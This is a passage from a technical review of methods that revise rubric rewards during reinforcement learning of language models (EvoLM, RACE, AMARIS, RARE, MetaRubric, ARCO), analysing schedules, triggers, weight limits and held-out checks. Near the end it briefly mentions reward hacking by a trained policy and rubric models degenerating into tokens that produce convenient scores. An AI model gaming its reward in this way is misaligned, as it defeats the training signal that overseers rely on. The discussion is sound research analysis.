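| 20 | 68.6 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

The policy scores rise as phases lengthen to 50 steps, then dip, which fits the idea that very frequent switching is harmful. But the scores span only 1.4 points, and there are other possible explanations for the low score at two steps. For example, the system generates responses ahead of training to save time, so they can come from a policy up to four steps old. That delay can be longer than a two-step phase.

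The policy's average score is also an insensitive measure of rubric quality. In another *EvoLM* experiment, without the format reward, only 23% of the rubrics still had a valid format at the end of training, yet the policy scored 69.5, slightly above the main run. Since damage this severe didn't lower the average, moderate oscillation might not either.

The simplest fixed schedule switches only once, training the generator to completion and then freezing it while the policy trains. This scored 68.0 or 68.3, depending on the source of the pairs. Alternating in fifty-step phases scored one point higher.

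### The variance argument for alternation

Rubric-ARM, the method of Xu, Liu and colleagues, instead alternates between training a rubric generator and training a judge, using response pairs with known preferences. The argument for alternating is based on the two-part variance formula given earlier.

The formula describes one sampled estimate of the generator's gradient, $\hat g = R\,u(r)$, where $R$ is 1 if the judge picks the preferred response under rubric $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $u(r)$ is defined as before. The first part of the variance comes from the judge's inconsistency under a given rubric, and the second from differences between rubrics.

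Alternating between training the judge and training the rubric generator can reduce variance in two ways. First, the judge trains on a fixed set of rubrics, so differences between rubrics that the generator might have written add no variance to the judge's gradient. Second, the judge is more reliable by the time the generator trains. This shrinks the part of the variance that contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the judge picks correctly. The factor falls from 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$.

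The second of these benefits depends on something the formula leaves out. Suppose that $p$ is the same for every rubric. Since $u(r)$ averages to zero, the two parts then add up to

$$p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2 + p^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2 = p\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

The total rises as the judge improves, from 0.6 to 0.9 times $\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$. If we first subtract the average reward from $R$, as GRPO does, the $p^2$ term disappears and the total instead falls from 0.24 to 0.09 times $\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$. A better judge therefore lowers the total only when we subtract a baseline of this kind.

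The first benefit requires the system to store its rubrics, because a generator with frozen weights still samples different rubrics for the same prompt. EvoRubrics reduces this variation without alternating, by averaging over four rubrics.

Even with these assumptions, the argument concerns variation at a single moment, not edits that undo one another. It also doesn't directly apply to EvoLM or EvoRubrics, where the judge stays the same while the policy changes.

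### Waiting for a trigger

Chen and colleagues argue that a fixed schedule keeps training the policy after its rewards have stopped being informative. Their evidence is the EvoLM-style run from the first section, in which the share of collapsed groups was between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000.

The effect of those groups depends on the implementation. The original EvoLM discards them and samples new prompts until it has 64 usable groups. With 29% of groups unusable, it would need to sample about 90 groups per step, and with 44%, about 114. The policy would still learn from every batch, but it would learn less in the same computing time.

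RACE (Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution) keeps EvoLM's setup of one model in two roles and a frozen judge, but uses measurements to decide when to switch.

**From policy to rubric.** At each policy step, RACE counts a group as saturated if the standard deviation of its rewards is at most 0.06 and their mean is above a set level. Let $f_t$ be the share of saturated groups among the 64 in the batch. The system keeps a moving average in which recent batches weigh most:

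$$\hat f_t = \alpha f_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat f_{t-1}.$$

When the average $\hat f_t$ reaches a threshold, initially 0.40, rubric training begins. The average restarts from zero at the next policy phase, which imposes a minimum wait before the next switch. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the average takes 16 steps to reach 0.40 if half the groups are saturated throughout, and 29 steps if 42% are. The same setting would eventually cut the sampling error in the measured share of saturated groups from about 6 percentage points to 1.4, so a single odd batch is very unlikely to trigger a switch.

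**From rubric to policy.** RACE stops training the generator when its reward no longer improves. It compares the average reward $\bar r$ over the last $W$ steps with the average over the $W$ steps before that, with $W = 5$:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\bar r_s \;-\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-2W+1}^{t-W}\bar r_s.$$

Policy training resumes once $\Delta_t$ is at or below a threshold, initially 0.005. $\Delta_t$ is computed from ten noisy step averages. If chance moves each average by 0.02, the standard error of $\Delta_t$ is about 0.013, more than twice the threshold. The test will then often end the generator's training while it is still improving slowly.

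### Poor rubrics and uniform responses

A group of responses with nearly equal rewards needs a new rubric only if the responses differ. RACE tries to check this in two stages.

It first looks for groups with too little variation in reward. A group qualifies if its standard deviation is at most 0.03, or if at least 70% of its pairs of responses are tied. The tie rate is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of pairs whose rewards differ by less than } \epsilon}{G(G-1)/2},$$

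where $G = 8$, so there are 28 pairs.

RACE then measures how much the responses within each of these groups differ. It calculates the share of three-token sequences that are distinct and the average distance between the responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. If both are low, RACE treats the responses as uniform. Otherwise it attributes the problem to the rubric and stores the group for training the generator. It leaves both kinds of group out of policy training and trains the policy on the remaining groups as usual.

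The idea is sound, but the published settings seem to prevent it from working. The threshold for the ratio of distinct sequences is 0.05. Eight identical copies of a response without internal repetition have a ratio of 1/8, or 0.125, so even they would not count as uniform. Unless the responses repeat themselves heavily, RACE will attribute nearly every tied group to a flaw in the rubric.

The tie rule can also discard useful evidence. If seven responses score 0.9 and one scores 0.1 because of a serious mistake, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied. At the initial threshold, the policy therefore learns nothing from the group, even though the scores have a standard deviation of 0.26.

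From each stored group, RACE keeps the responses that scored highest and lowest under the old rubric. A new rubric earns

$$\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old gap between the two scores, $m$ is the gap under the new rubric, and clip limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. A rubric that widens the gap gains reward up to the limit, and one that reverses the order loses it. This discourages the generator from overturning its earlier judgements on these pairs, whether those judgements were right or wrong. When the two responses tied exactly, a fixed rule decides which counts as better, so the generator learns from an arbitrary preference. Chen and colleagues found near ties in only 5.2% of the cases they analysed, which is surprisingly few given how many groups had no variation at all.

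The evidence can also be fairly old. The store holds 2,048 groups, so if roughly a quarter of the groups in each batch go into it, it covers about 130 policy steps, or five policy phases of typical length.

### Moving the thresholds

A threshold that suits the start of training may be wrong later. RACE therefore uses proportional control, in which the size of each adjustment depends on how far a measurement is from its target. The target length is 25 steps for policy phases and 12 for rubric phases. With $\bar L$ and $\bar M$ for the average lengths of recent phases, the updates are

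$$\tau_{\text{sat}} \leftarrow \tau_{\text{sat}} - \eta\,\frac{\bar L - 25}{25}, \qquad \tau_{\text{imp}} \leftarrow \tau_{\text{imp}} + \eta'\,\frac{\bar M - 12}{12},$$

where $\tau_{\text{sat}}$ is the threshold for saturated groups, $\tau_{\text{imp}}$ is the threshold for improvement, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ set the speed of adjustment. RACE also keeps both thresholds within fixed limits. If recent policy phases averaged 30 steps, the first error is 0.2, and the lower threshold makes the next switch come sooner.

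This makes RACE a compromise between a trigger and a fixed schedule. Policy phases varied in length, averaging 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, as the policy saturated its rubrics sooner. Rubric phases stayed close to 12 steps, just above the minimum set by the plateau test, which first runs at step 11.

A second controller adjusts the standard-deviation and tie-rate thresholds to bring the share of groups that RACE sets aside to 20%. It probably can't reach that target, because groups with zero variation always count as degenerate, and they made up 24.5% of those that Chen and colleagues examined. With the share stuck above 20%, the controller would lower the standard-deviation threshold from 0.03 to zero in roughly 100 policy steps and keep raising the tie-rate threshold towards 100%. RACE would then set aside little more than exact ties, which give no advantages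 anyway.

### What RACE's comparisons show

All versions in the table trained the policy for 500 steps. The policy column averages eight benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with the twelve-benchmark averages above.

| Version of RACE | Policy | Rubrics (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Static thresholds | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
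| Policy also trains on groups with little variation | 70.8 | 48.7 |

The trigger appears to add about 1.6 points over random or fixed phases, and the moving thresholds account for 0.9 of those points. However, the fixed version also has longer phases than RACE and gives the generator as many steps as the policy, while RACE gives it fewer than half as many. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps, which would separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of a better schedule.

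With shorter targets of 10 and 5 steps, the average fell to 71.4. If the two five-step windows stayed in place, the rubric phases could not be as short as their target, so this run mainly shortened the policy phases. Nearly half of the total drop across the eight benchmarks came from BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where the score fell from 72.3 to 66.4.

The last row of the table raises doubt about all these differences. The score was 2.2 points lower with the filter off, but switching it off should have changed little if the controller soon reduced the filter to exact ties. Perhaps the filter had its effect in the first hundred steps, or perhaps gaps of about two points can arise between training runs with no important difference in method. Chen and colleagues ran the full method three times but don't report the spread of scores, and they took the scores of competing methods from earlier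 reports.

RACE's clearest advantage is that it reached these scores with fewer rubric updates, 200 compared with 500 for EvoLM over the same number of policy updates.

RACE's advantage over fixed phases is not evidence that its rubrics oscillate less, because neither the share of groups without variation nor the benchmark averages count edit reversals. The first measures lost signal, and the second measures final quality. A generator could swing between two kinds of rubric that both separate the responses well without increasing the share of groups without variation.

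### Do frequent edits destabilise training?

If frequent revisions do harm, the systems that revise most often should end up with the worst policies. The shortest phases scored lowest in *EvoLM*, and shorter phases also hurt RACE. But both systems use one set of weights for the policy and the rubric generator, so every rubric phase can change how the policy answers. Frequent switching might therefore hurt the policy even if the rubrics were fine. *EvoLM* also tests a version with two separate models, which scored the same 69.3 as the shared version, but it tests this only with 50-step phases.

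AMARIS allows a cleaner test because its updater edits text and does not change the policy's weights. Wu and colleagues had it revise the rubric every 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 steps. Revising every two steps was marginally best on most benchmarks, but on six of the seven, scores varied by at most 0.7 points across the five intervals. The AMARIS retrieval experiments suggested that differences of that size can arise by chance.

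Over 400 steps, an updater that acts at every step has 400 opportunities to undo its own edits, while one that acts every eight steps has 50. The resulting policies were still about equally good, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

The AMARIS result is weaker evidence against the claim that frequent edits oscillate. AMARIS can look up its earlier edits and make fewer new ones, which may protect it from the worst effects of a short interval. An updater without memory might do worse when it revises at every step than at every eighth. Revising without memory also barely changed the benchmark scores, so they leave little room to detect a difference between intervals. A count of reversals at each interval would be more informative if it adjusted for the number of updates. The eight-step limit in Wu and colleagues' definition would also need to change, because at an interval of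 eight steps it covers only consecutive updates.

Each update uses 2.7 million tokens, so revising at every step uses about 1.1 billion tokens in a run, compared with about 135 million when revising every eight steps. In these results, most of the extra tokens produced no measurable improvement.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rubric has to be fully up to date. In the synchronous version, training pauses until the updater finishes. In the asynchronous version, the default, training continues while the updater works, so the rubric in use can be one version behind.

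| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| HealthBench | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| IFBench | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| WritingBench | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Training time | about 146 hours | about 80 hours |

The largest gap on any of the seven benchmarks is 0.4 points, and it favours the older rubric. Using a rubric one version behind therefore did no visible harm, and it cut training time by 45%. This system revises at every step, so the rubric was only one step out of date. In a system that revises every 50 steps, a one-version lag would be much longer.

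### Why waiting is not damping

Waiting longer between rubric edits gives the updater more evidence and lets the effect of the last edit appear. But the policy keeps training against the old rubric in the meantime, so it moves further before anyone corrects it. Less frequent edits therefore may not calm the system.

In the two-equation model, $a$ is how far the policy moves between revisions for each unit of tilt in the rubric. If it moves 0.05 per training step, an interval of $n$ steps gives $a = 0.05n$. The table varies only the interval, keeping the updater's reaction at $h = 0.4$ and the damping at $d = 0.3$ per revision.

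| Steps between revisions | $a$ | $ah$ | Factor per revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | Settles without overshooting |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Swings die out quickly |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Swings die out slowly |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Swings continue at the same size |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.05 | Swings grow |

The loop settles only if $ah$ is less than $d$, and a longer interval increases $a$. An updater that waits twice as long therefore has to react half as strongly to stay equally stable. If damping depends on training time, for example because edits expire after a set number of steps, more of the old tilt disappears during a longer wait, which offsets some of the increase in $a$.

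The same problem occurs in the on-off version of the model, where the policy moves by a fixed amount whatever the size of the tilt. Doubling the interval between revisions doubles that amount and increases the lasting swings from 1.5 to 3 in each direction.

The model may also explain why AMARIS tolerated a rubric that was one version behind. With $d = 0.25$ and $ah = 0.2$, a lag of one revision raises the factor from 0.975 to 1.049, so swings grow instead of fading. With $ah = 0.02$, the factor only rises from 0.877 to 0.891, so they still fade. A single training step moves the policy very little, so a system that revises at every step is probably closer to the second case.

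A saturation trigger like RACE's can delay a revision for an especially long time. Suppose a brevity criterion has begun to make answers too terse. As long as some answers are still long, the criterion scores them differently from the short ones, so the rewards vary and the trigger doesn't fire. The group saturates only when every answer is brief, and by then the criterion has pushed the policy as far as it can. A trigger based on measures of behaviour, such as average length and completeness on a fixed set of prompts, could start a revision before that point.

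## How much to change at once: anchors, budgets and bounded weights

Once a schedule or trigger starts a revision, the updater could rewrite the whole rubric. Designers can restrict which criteria may change, how many may change at once, and how far the weights and wording may move from a reference. In the library example, they could protect the criterion on taking a clear position, allow one replacement per revision, keep every weight within 20% of its original value, or penalise unfamiliar phrasing.

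Each limit keeps part of the reward unchanged, so one misleading batch can do less damage. The limits also block some edits that would have improved the reward.

### Replacing only saturated criteria

RARE, the method that Tian and colleagues developed for script writing, restricts both which criteria may change and how many. After the policy has written eight scripts for a prompt, a revision runs as follows:

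1. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores every script on every criterion in the prompt's rubric.
2. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement only if all eight scripts get full marks for it.
3. The updater, GPT-5.4, replaces up to three eligible criteria. It bases the new ones on differences between the scripts that the remaining criteria miss, and each new criterion keeps the maximum score of the old one.
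4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria.
5. GRPO updates the policy using these new scores and the existing scores for all other criteria. The revised rubric stays in place for the prompt's next visit.

In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the prompt required. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

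Because maximum scores never change, rewards always run from 0 to 1. If $m_j$ is the maximum for criterion $j$ and $U$ is the set of replaced criteria, a response's reward can change by at most

$$|\tilde r_i - r_i| \le \frac{\sum_{j\in U} m_j}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

The reward can only fall, since every response already had full marks on the old criteria. The limit also depends on the length of the rubric, which initially ranged from three to eight criteria. Three replacements affect at most 37.5% of the reward in a rubric of eight equally weighted criteria, but they could affect all of it in a rubric of three.

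A limit on the change in rewards doesn't limit the change in advantages in the same way. Suppose four scripts have the invented scores below, and the updater replaces coverage with causal explanation.

| Script | Other criteria (8) | Coverage (2) | Old reward | Old advantage | Explanation (2) | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 0.9 | +1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.23 |
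| B | 7 | 2 | 0.9 | +1 | 2 | 0.9 | +1.61 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | −1 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.23 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.15 |

No reward falls by more than 0.2, but the update now makes script A less likely instead of more likely. That reversal may be right, because A fails to explain its plot, but the reward limit alone can't guarantee that it is. If every old criterion has saturated, the new criteria determine all the advantages.

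The limit of three replacements rarely mattered. Three runs, each on a different type of video, produced 3,336 revisions, or about one for every three visits to a prompt. These revisions replaced 5,273 criteria, an average of 1.6 each. More than three criteria had saturated in only 5.9% of cases. Tian and colleagues didn't train with any other limit, so it isn't known whether a higher or lower one would affect the results.

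### Is eight out of eight enough?

A policy can get full marks on eight responses without having mastered a criterion. Using stored scores, Tian and colleagues tested how often a criterion would look saturated in a smaller group even though at least one of the full eight responses had missed full marks. The error rate was 13.2% with four responses and 4.7% with six. It is zero with eight only because the full eight are the standard for comparison, and a larger group would presumably reveal more errors.

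A second test gives a better idea of the problem. For 940 revisions from the first pass through the training prompts, the researchers sampled eight new scripts at two later points and scored them on both the old and the new criteria. The table shows how often at least one script missed full marks. (The figures for the old criteria follow from the published share of groups with full marks.)

| Scripts | New criteria | Old criteria |
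|---|---|---|
| Those that prompted the revision | 73.2% | 0% |
| Sampled after the first pass | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| Sampled at the end of training | 43.4% | 33.7% |

The new criteria seem far more informative on the original scripts, but their lead is only about ten percentage points on later scripts. Regression to the mean would largely produce this difference, since the updater chose the old criteria because eight scripts happened to satisfy them. Inconsistent judging may also explain some of it.

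Losing the old criteria caused no visible relapse. Their average score on the new scripts was 0.943 after the first pass and 0.957 at the end, although most of them no longer earned any reward. Tian and colleagues conclude that earlier requirements remain largely satisfied. That is a fair description of the average, but for about a third of the prompts, an old criterion would have distinguished between scripts again at the end of training.

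Requiring saturation on two successive visits would reduce these premature replacements. But training went through the prompts only twice in this experiment, so the requirement would have prevented nearly all replacements until the second pass.

RARE's restriction to saturated criteria has its own drawback. A mistaken criterion, such as the one about limewater's specificity, stays in the rubric until the model has learned to repeat the false claim in every response in the group.

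### The test for shared rubrics

RARE also has a version for rubrics that all prompts of one video type share. This version can rewrite criteria that have not saturated, so it needs a different safeguard. At five evenly spaced points in training, the updater reads between 12 and 16 scripts, each from a different prompt. Each script is the one whose reward was closest to the median for its group. The judge then scores the same scripts under the proposed rubric, which takes effect only if

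- at least 12 scripts have valid scores under both versions;
- the new rewards include at least two different values;
- the average reward changes by no more than 0.35.

These loose conditions allow an average of 0.80 to fall to 0.45 and eleven of twelve scripts to receive the same reward. The test also compares scripts for different prompts, while GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. A proposed rubric could pass because some prompts are easier than others, even if it gave all eight responses to each prompt the same score.

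A new rubric that reverses the scores could also pass the test. If half the scripts scored 0.8 and half 0.4, swapping the two scores would leave the average unchanged. The test therefore rules out a rubric that is useless or extreme on these scripts, but not one that undoes an earlier edit.

The first accepted revision for each video type helped. In the paired runs described earlier, the revised rubric's average advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after twenty.

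### RARE's results

Tian and colleagues trained separate Qwen3-4B policies for three video types: 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action. GPT-5.4 then scored scripts for 596 new prompts on twelve fixed measures. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the three video types and four training seeds.

| Rubric in training | Score | Difference from matching fixed rubric |
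|---|---|---|
| **Separate rubric for each prompt** | | |
| Fixed | 71.98 | – |
| RARE, replacements aimed at observed flaws | 75.80 | +3.82 |
| RARE, replacements aimed at desired qualities | 73.96 | +1.98 |
| RARE, both kinds | 74.63 | +2.65 |
| RLER, adapted | 70.37 | −1.61 |
| **Shared rubric for each video type** | | |
| Fixed | 72.81 | – |
| RARE | 73.89 | +1.08 |
| MPO, adapted | 71.61 | −1.20 |

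The untrained policy scored 63.66, so the fixed rubrics account for most of the improvement. The published results don't include the spread between seeds, but the gains are consistent across video types, ranging from 3.55 to 4.02 points for replacements aimed at flaws and from 0.86 to 1.25 for revised shared rubrics.

GPT-5.4 both wrote the rubrics and scored the final scripts, which is a concern, but two other comparisons support the result for flaws. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred those scripts to the ones from fixed rubrics for every video type. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs without knowing which script was which, and the majority favoured the RARE script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13. Scores also rose on two other text tasks, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on WritingBench and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5 on BiGGen Bench, though each had only one training run.

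Under identical limits on how much the updater could change, aiming criteria at flaws rather than desired qualities added 1.84 points, about half of the 3.82-point gain. A criterion aimed at a flaw gives full marks when the flaw is absent and fewer as it becomes more severe. These criteria identified at least one script that deserved less than full marks in 80.0% of revisions, compared with 68.5% for criteria aimed at desired qualities. They were also less likely to saturate later (24.5% against 34.1%).

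The scores don't show how much the limits contribute, because no run let the same updater replace criteria that still distinguished between scripts. The runs with separate rubrics don't test for oscillation either, because each prompt came up only twice. An updater could replace a criterion on the first visit and restore it on the second, but training would end before it could repeat the change.

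### Did revision harm the other methods?

Adapted MPO and RLER both did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. They used the same policy, judge and updater as RARE, so weaker models can't explain the difference. Either the way they revised the rubric or the way Tian and colleagues adapted them must matter.

RLER could plausibly do harm by reducing the influence of useful criteria without deleting them. It keeps its initial criteria permanently, but on each visit it adds up to five new ones and carries over up to five from the previous visit. If it starts with six criteria and all criteria have equal value, the initial ones could make up only 6 of 16 on the second visit, or 37.5% of the available reward. RARE avoids this because each new criterion takes over the points of a saturated one.

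However, the new setting removed some advantages the two methods had in their original studies. RLER was designed for a research agent and could turn newly retrieved facts into criteria, but the script writers had no search results. Each prompt was visited only twice, so RLER could carry criteria over only once. MPO lost the boost it got from a longer scale under PPO, because GRPO cancels that effect.

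The losses also varied by type. MPO trailed the fixed shared rubrics by 2.75 points in 2D animation, but by only 0.57 and 0.28 points in the other two types. RLER trailed them by 3.34 points in 2D animation and 1.82 in live action, but beat them by 0.33 points in 3D and stop-motion animation.

A different team, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found similar results in *ARCO*, where they trained agents to answer questions by searching supplied passages. On all three question sets and with both base models, agents trained with their adapted version of RLER gave fewer exactly correct answers than agents trained with the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points (only two of 500 questions) to 5.8. In the worst case, the agent scored 32.2%, down from 34.4% before training.

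Each team adapted a competitor's method while developing its own, so uneven tuning could explain the losses. But the repeated losses make it more credible that adding criteria can damage a reward. They don't show that revision is harmful in general, since RARE improved on the same fixed rubrics. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could remove the limits on RARE's updater one at a time.

### Bounding how far weights move

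An updater can also keep every criterion and change only the weights. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) does this for medical models, and revises the wording separately. It puts each criterion in one of four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication (something the response must avoid). It also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one fact differs, such as the patient's age, and labels how each criterion changes between the two. Criteria with the same severity and label form a group.

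The weight of a criterion in severity class $h$ and group $g$ is

$$w = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g},$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the class and $\tau_g$ is an adjustment that starts at zero. At the end of each training stage, a separate call to the judging model measures $L_g$, the share of the group's criteria that the policy fails. The adjustment then becomes

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L),$$

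where $\bar L$ is the average error over all groups and $\eta$ is the step size, 0.1 in the reported configuration. Groups that fail more often than average gain weight, and the others lose it. Clipping then keeps each adjustment between $-c$ and $c$, with

$$c = \log \min_h \frac{\omega_{h+1}}{\omega_h},$$

and centring shifts the adjustments so that they average zero.

For example, if the base weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with one group in each class, the smallest ratio between neighbouring weights is 4/3, so $c = \log(4/3) \approx 0.288$. No weight can then rise by more than a third or fall by more than a quarter.

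| Class | Base weight | Error | Adjustment after one update | New weight | Range allowed by clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice-to-have | 1 | 20% | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Should-have | 2 | 30% | −0.01 | 1.98 | 1.50 to 2.67 |
| Must-have | 3 | 40% | 0 | 3.00 | 2.25 to 4.00 |
| Contraindication | 4 | 70% | +0.03 | 4.12 | 3.00 to 5.33 |

If the errors stayed the same, the contraindications would take ten updates to reach the upper limit.

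The allowed ranges overlap, so clipping alone wouldn't keep the classes in order. For example, a must-have could rise to 4.00 while a contraindication fell to 3.00. Fan and Yoon therefore add a rule that, among criteria with the same label, a more severe class must have a higher weight.

Centring has no direct effect on the reward, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. It mainly prevents the adjustments from drifting towards a limit together. The order of centring and clipping isn't specified, and if centring comes second, it can push an adjustment slightly past the limit.

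In the reported configuration, the base weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8, and clipping lets each weight rise at most 20% above its base or fall at most about 17% below it. A single update can change a weight by no more than about 10%, even before clipping. In an illustration in the paper, two criteria start with equal weights of 6 and move to 5 and 8. Their ratio of 1.6 exceeds the 1.44 that clipping allows.

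The small step size also reduces the effect of noise. With a true error rate of 30% and one judgement from each of 96 responses, the standard error of the estimate is 4.7 percentage points. A misestimate of that size moves a weight by only about 0.5%.

But the rule doesn't prevent the kind of reversal shown earlier with weights of 1.01 and 0.99. Two must-have criteria with different labels start with equal weights, so even a tiny first adjustment can decide which prevails. The severity order doesn't rank them because both have the same severity.

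Fan and Yoon tested the method with frozen weights but not with unclipped ones, and used one training seed per configuration. Their results can't show whether clipping prevents oscillation.

### What a cap does to a cycle

Under MetaRubric's rule, an adjustment persists after a group's error returns to the average, until below-average errors reverse it. In the two-equation model, this corresponds to zero damping, where swings grow without limit. Capping the rubric's tilt, $u$, stops that growth. The table shows this for $a = 0.5$, $h = 0.4$ and $d = 0$, starting from answers that are too long ($x = 1$).

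| Cap on the rubric's tilt | First revision at which answers are no longer too long | Later swings in length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Keep growing |
| 0.5 | 6 | About 0.78 each way |
| 0.25 | 9 | About 0.39 each way |
| 0.1 | 21 | About 0.16 each way |

Halving the cap halves the size of the lasting oscillation but slows the first correction. With a cap of 0.1, the updater detects the fault immediately but needs 21 revisions to correct it. In this model, a cap reduces oscillation, but ending it still requires damping.

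The severity classes are also a kind of anchor, and a mistake in them can persist. If someone marks a minor point of style as a must-have, its weight of 6 can fall only to 5 under the reported settings. Whatever the evidence suggests, it will always count for more than a should-have criterion with the same label and a weight below 5.

### Protected criteria and a reward budget

A designer can keep some criteria fixed, as RLER does with its initial criteria. A series of edits that each look reasonable then can't gradually change what these anchors require.

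A criterion that is protected from edits can still lose influence. As RLER adds new criteria, the initial ones determine a smaller share of the reward, even though their text and weights stay the same.

A reward budget addresses this by fixing the criteria's total weight, so new criteria have to take their weight from existing ones. AMARIS followed this principle on a small scale when it merged three overlapping criteria into one and gave it their combined weight.

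In GRPO, the advantages depend on the balance between criteria. A fixed budget for the whole rubric rules out doubling every weight, which would leave the advantages the same, but allows moving weight from accuracy to style, which can reverse them. Such a budget therefore protects an anchor only if the anchor's weight is also fixed or each type of requirement has its own budget.

If an anchor is wrong, it stays wrong throughout training. If the false claim about limewater were an anchor, responses that left it out would keep losing credit. Once every response included the claim, the criterion would saturate and seem harmless, but any response that later corrected the mistake would score lower. Anchors are safest for requirements that designers can check before training and expect to need throughout, such as not inventing facts. Budgets have a milder version of this problem, because the updater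 can penalise a serious new fault in the policy only by taking weight from criteria that may still be useful.

### Keeping the wording close to a reference

The fourth limit suits systems that train a model to write rubrics, because they have no fixed list of criteria to protect. In *ARCO*, a rubric model writes three criteria for each action an agent takes, such as a search or a final answer, and scores the action against them. The average of the three scores is the action's reward, $s_t$. Both the agent and the rubric model keep learning from the agent's latest attempts.

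The rubric model first learns from examples that GPT-5.4 wrote. After this warm-up, Tian, Zhang and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)_i,$$

averaged over the batch. $R$ is 1 if the agent's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the first part requires the scores for all the actions to add up to the outcome. The second part compares the current model with a frozen copy from the end of the warm-up. For each token $i$ of the rubric, the KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities for that token have moved from the copy's.

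Without this penalty, the rubric could degenerate into meaningless tokens that happen to produce convenient scores, and those scores would still add up correctly. The first part of the formula doesn't train the rubric's text directly, but it changes weights used for both scoring and writing, so the wording can deteriorate as a side effect.

The penalty measures changes in probability, which are only loosely related to changes in meaning. Suppose the frozen copy writes "not" at some point with probability 0.1 and the current model does so with probability 0.9. With one alternative word, the divergence is

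$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

That single change could reverse a criterion. A harmless change of style that moves twenty choices between synonyms from 40% to 60% adds 0.08 to the penalty for each choice, or 1.62 in total. The penalty is almost the same for both changes.

It also doesn't fix how the rubric model applies each criterion. The model could keep a criterion about searching for the right person word for word but give the same search a different score. This matters because search scores are only weakly related to success. A search by an agent that eventually answered correctly had a 58% to 65% chance of scoring higher than one by an agent that failed, where 50% is chance. For final answers, the figure was 82% to 87%.

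ARCO gave the most exactly correct answers in all six combinations of question set and base model, but no reported comparison tests it without the wording penalty. One version used the same three criteria for every action. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, that version scored 38.0% with Qwen3-4B, against 42.8% for the full method, and 35.0% against 36.4% with Llama-3.2-3B. The drop suggests that completely fixed wording is too restrictive for such agents, but it can't be attributed to a lack of change during training, because that version also couldn't write different criteria for a search and a final answer.

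A strong penalty would preserve the weaknesses of the warm-up examples. If GPT-5.4 rarely wrote criteria about a fault that the agent develops later, the penalty would strongly discourage the rubric model from introducing them. Tian, Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the penalty in advance and suggest, as future work, adjusting the pace of training to the amount of drift.

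## Checking an edit before it takes effect

Limiting the size of an edit doesn't distinguish bad edits from good ones. A held-out check is meant to do so by testing the edit on cases that the updater didn't use to write it. Tian and colleagues test revised shared rubrics by rescoring the scripts that prompted the revision, so their test isn't held out.

### Agreement, separation and training

A check can test whether the edited rubric agrees better with trusted judgements, whether it still distinguishes between responses, or whether training on it produces a better policy. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the false criterion about limewater separates responses well, but a chemist would reject it. The criterion that limewater turns milky always matches the chemist's judgement, but it no longer separates responses once they all mention it.

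Separation is the easiest to test, but a proper test needs an independent assessment of response quality as well as the judge's scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, defines a "low signal" rubric as one that gives nearly equal scores to responses of substantively different quality, and the scores alone can't show whether the quality differs.

Training on the edited rubric is the most direct test, but it requires the most compute. It also gives little help with fixing the rubric. Qi, Dickens and colleagues argue in *RIFT* that training results alone offer no principled way to diagnose what is wrong with a rubric.

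A short trial can also miss a later decline. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A 20-step trial would probably have detected only the gain. *Rubric Dropout*, which measured quality independently of the training judge and the rubric, also found that reward hacking sets in late.

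### One wording revision in MetaRubric

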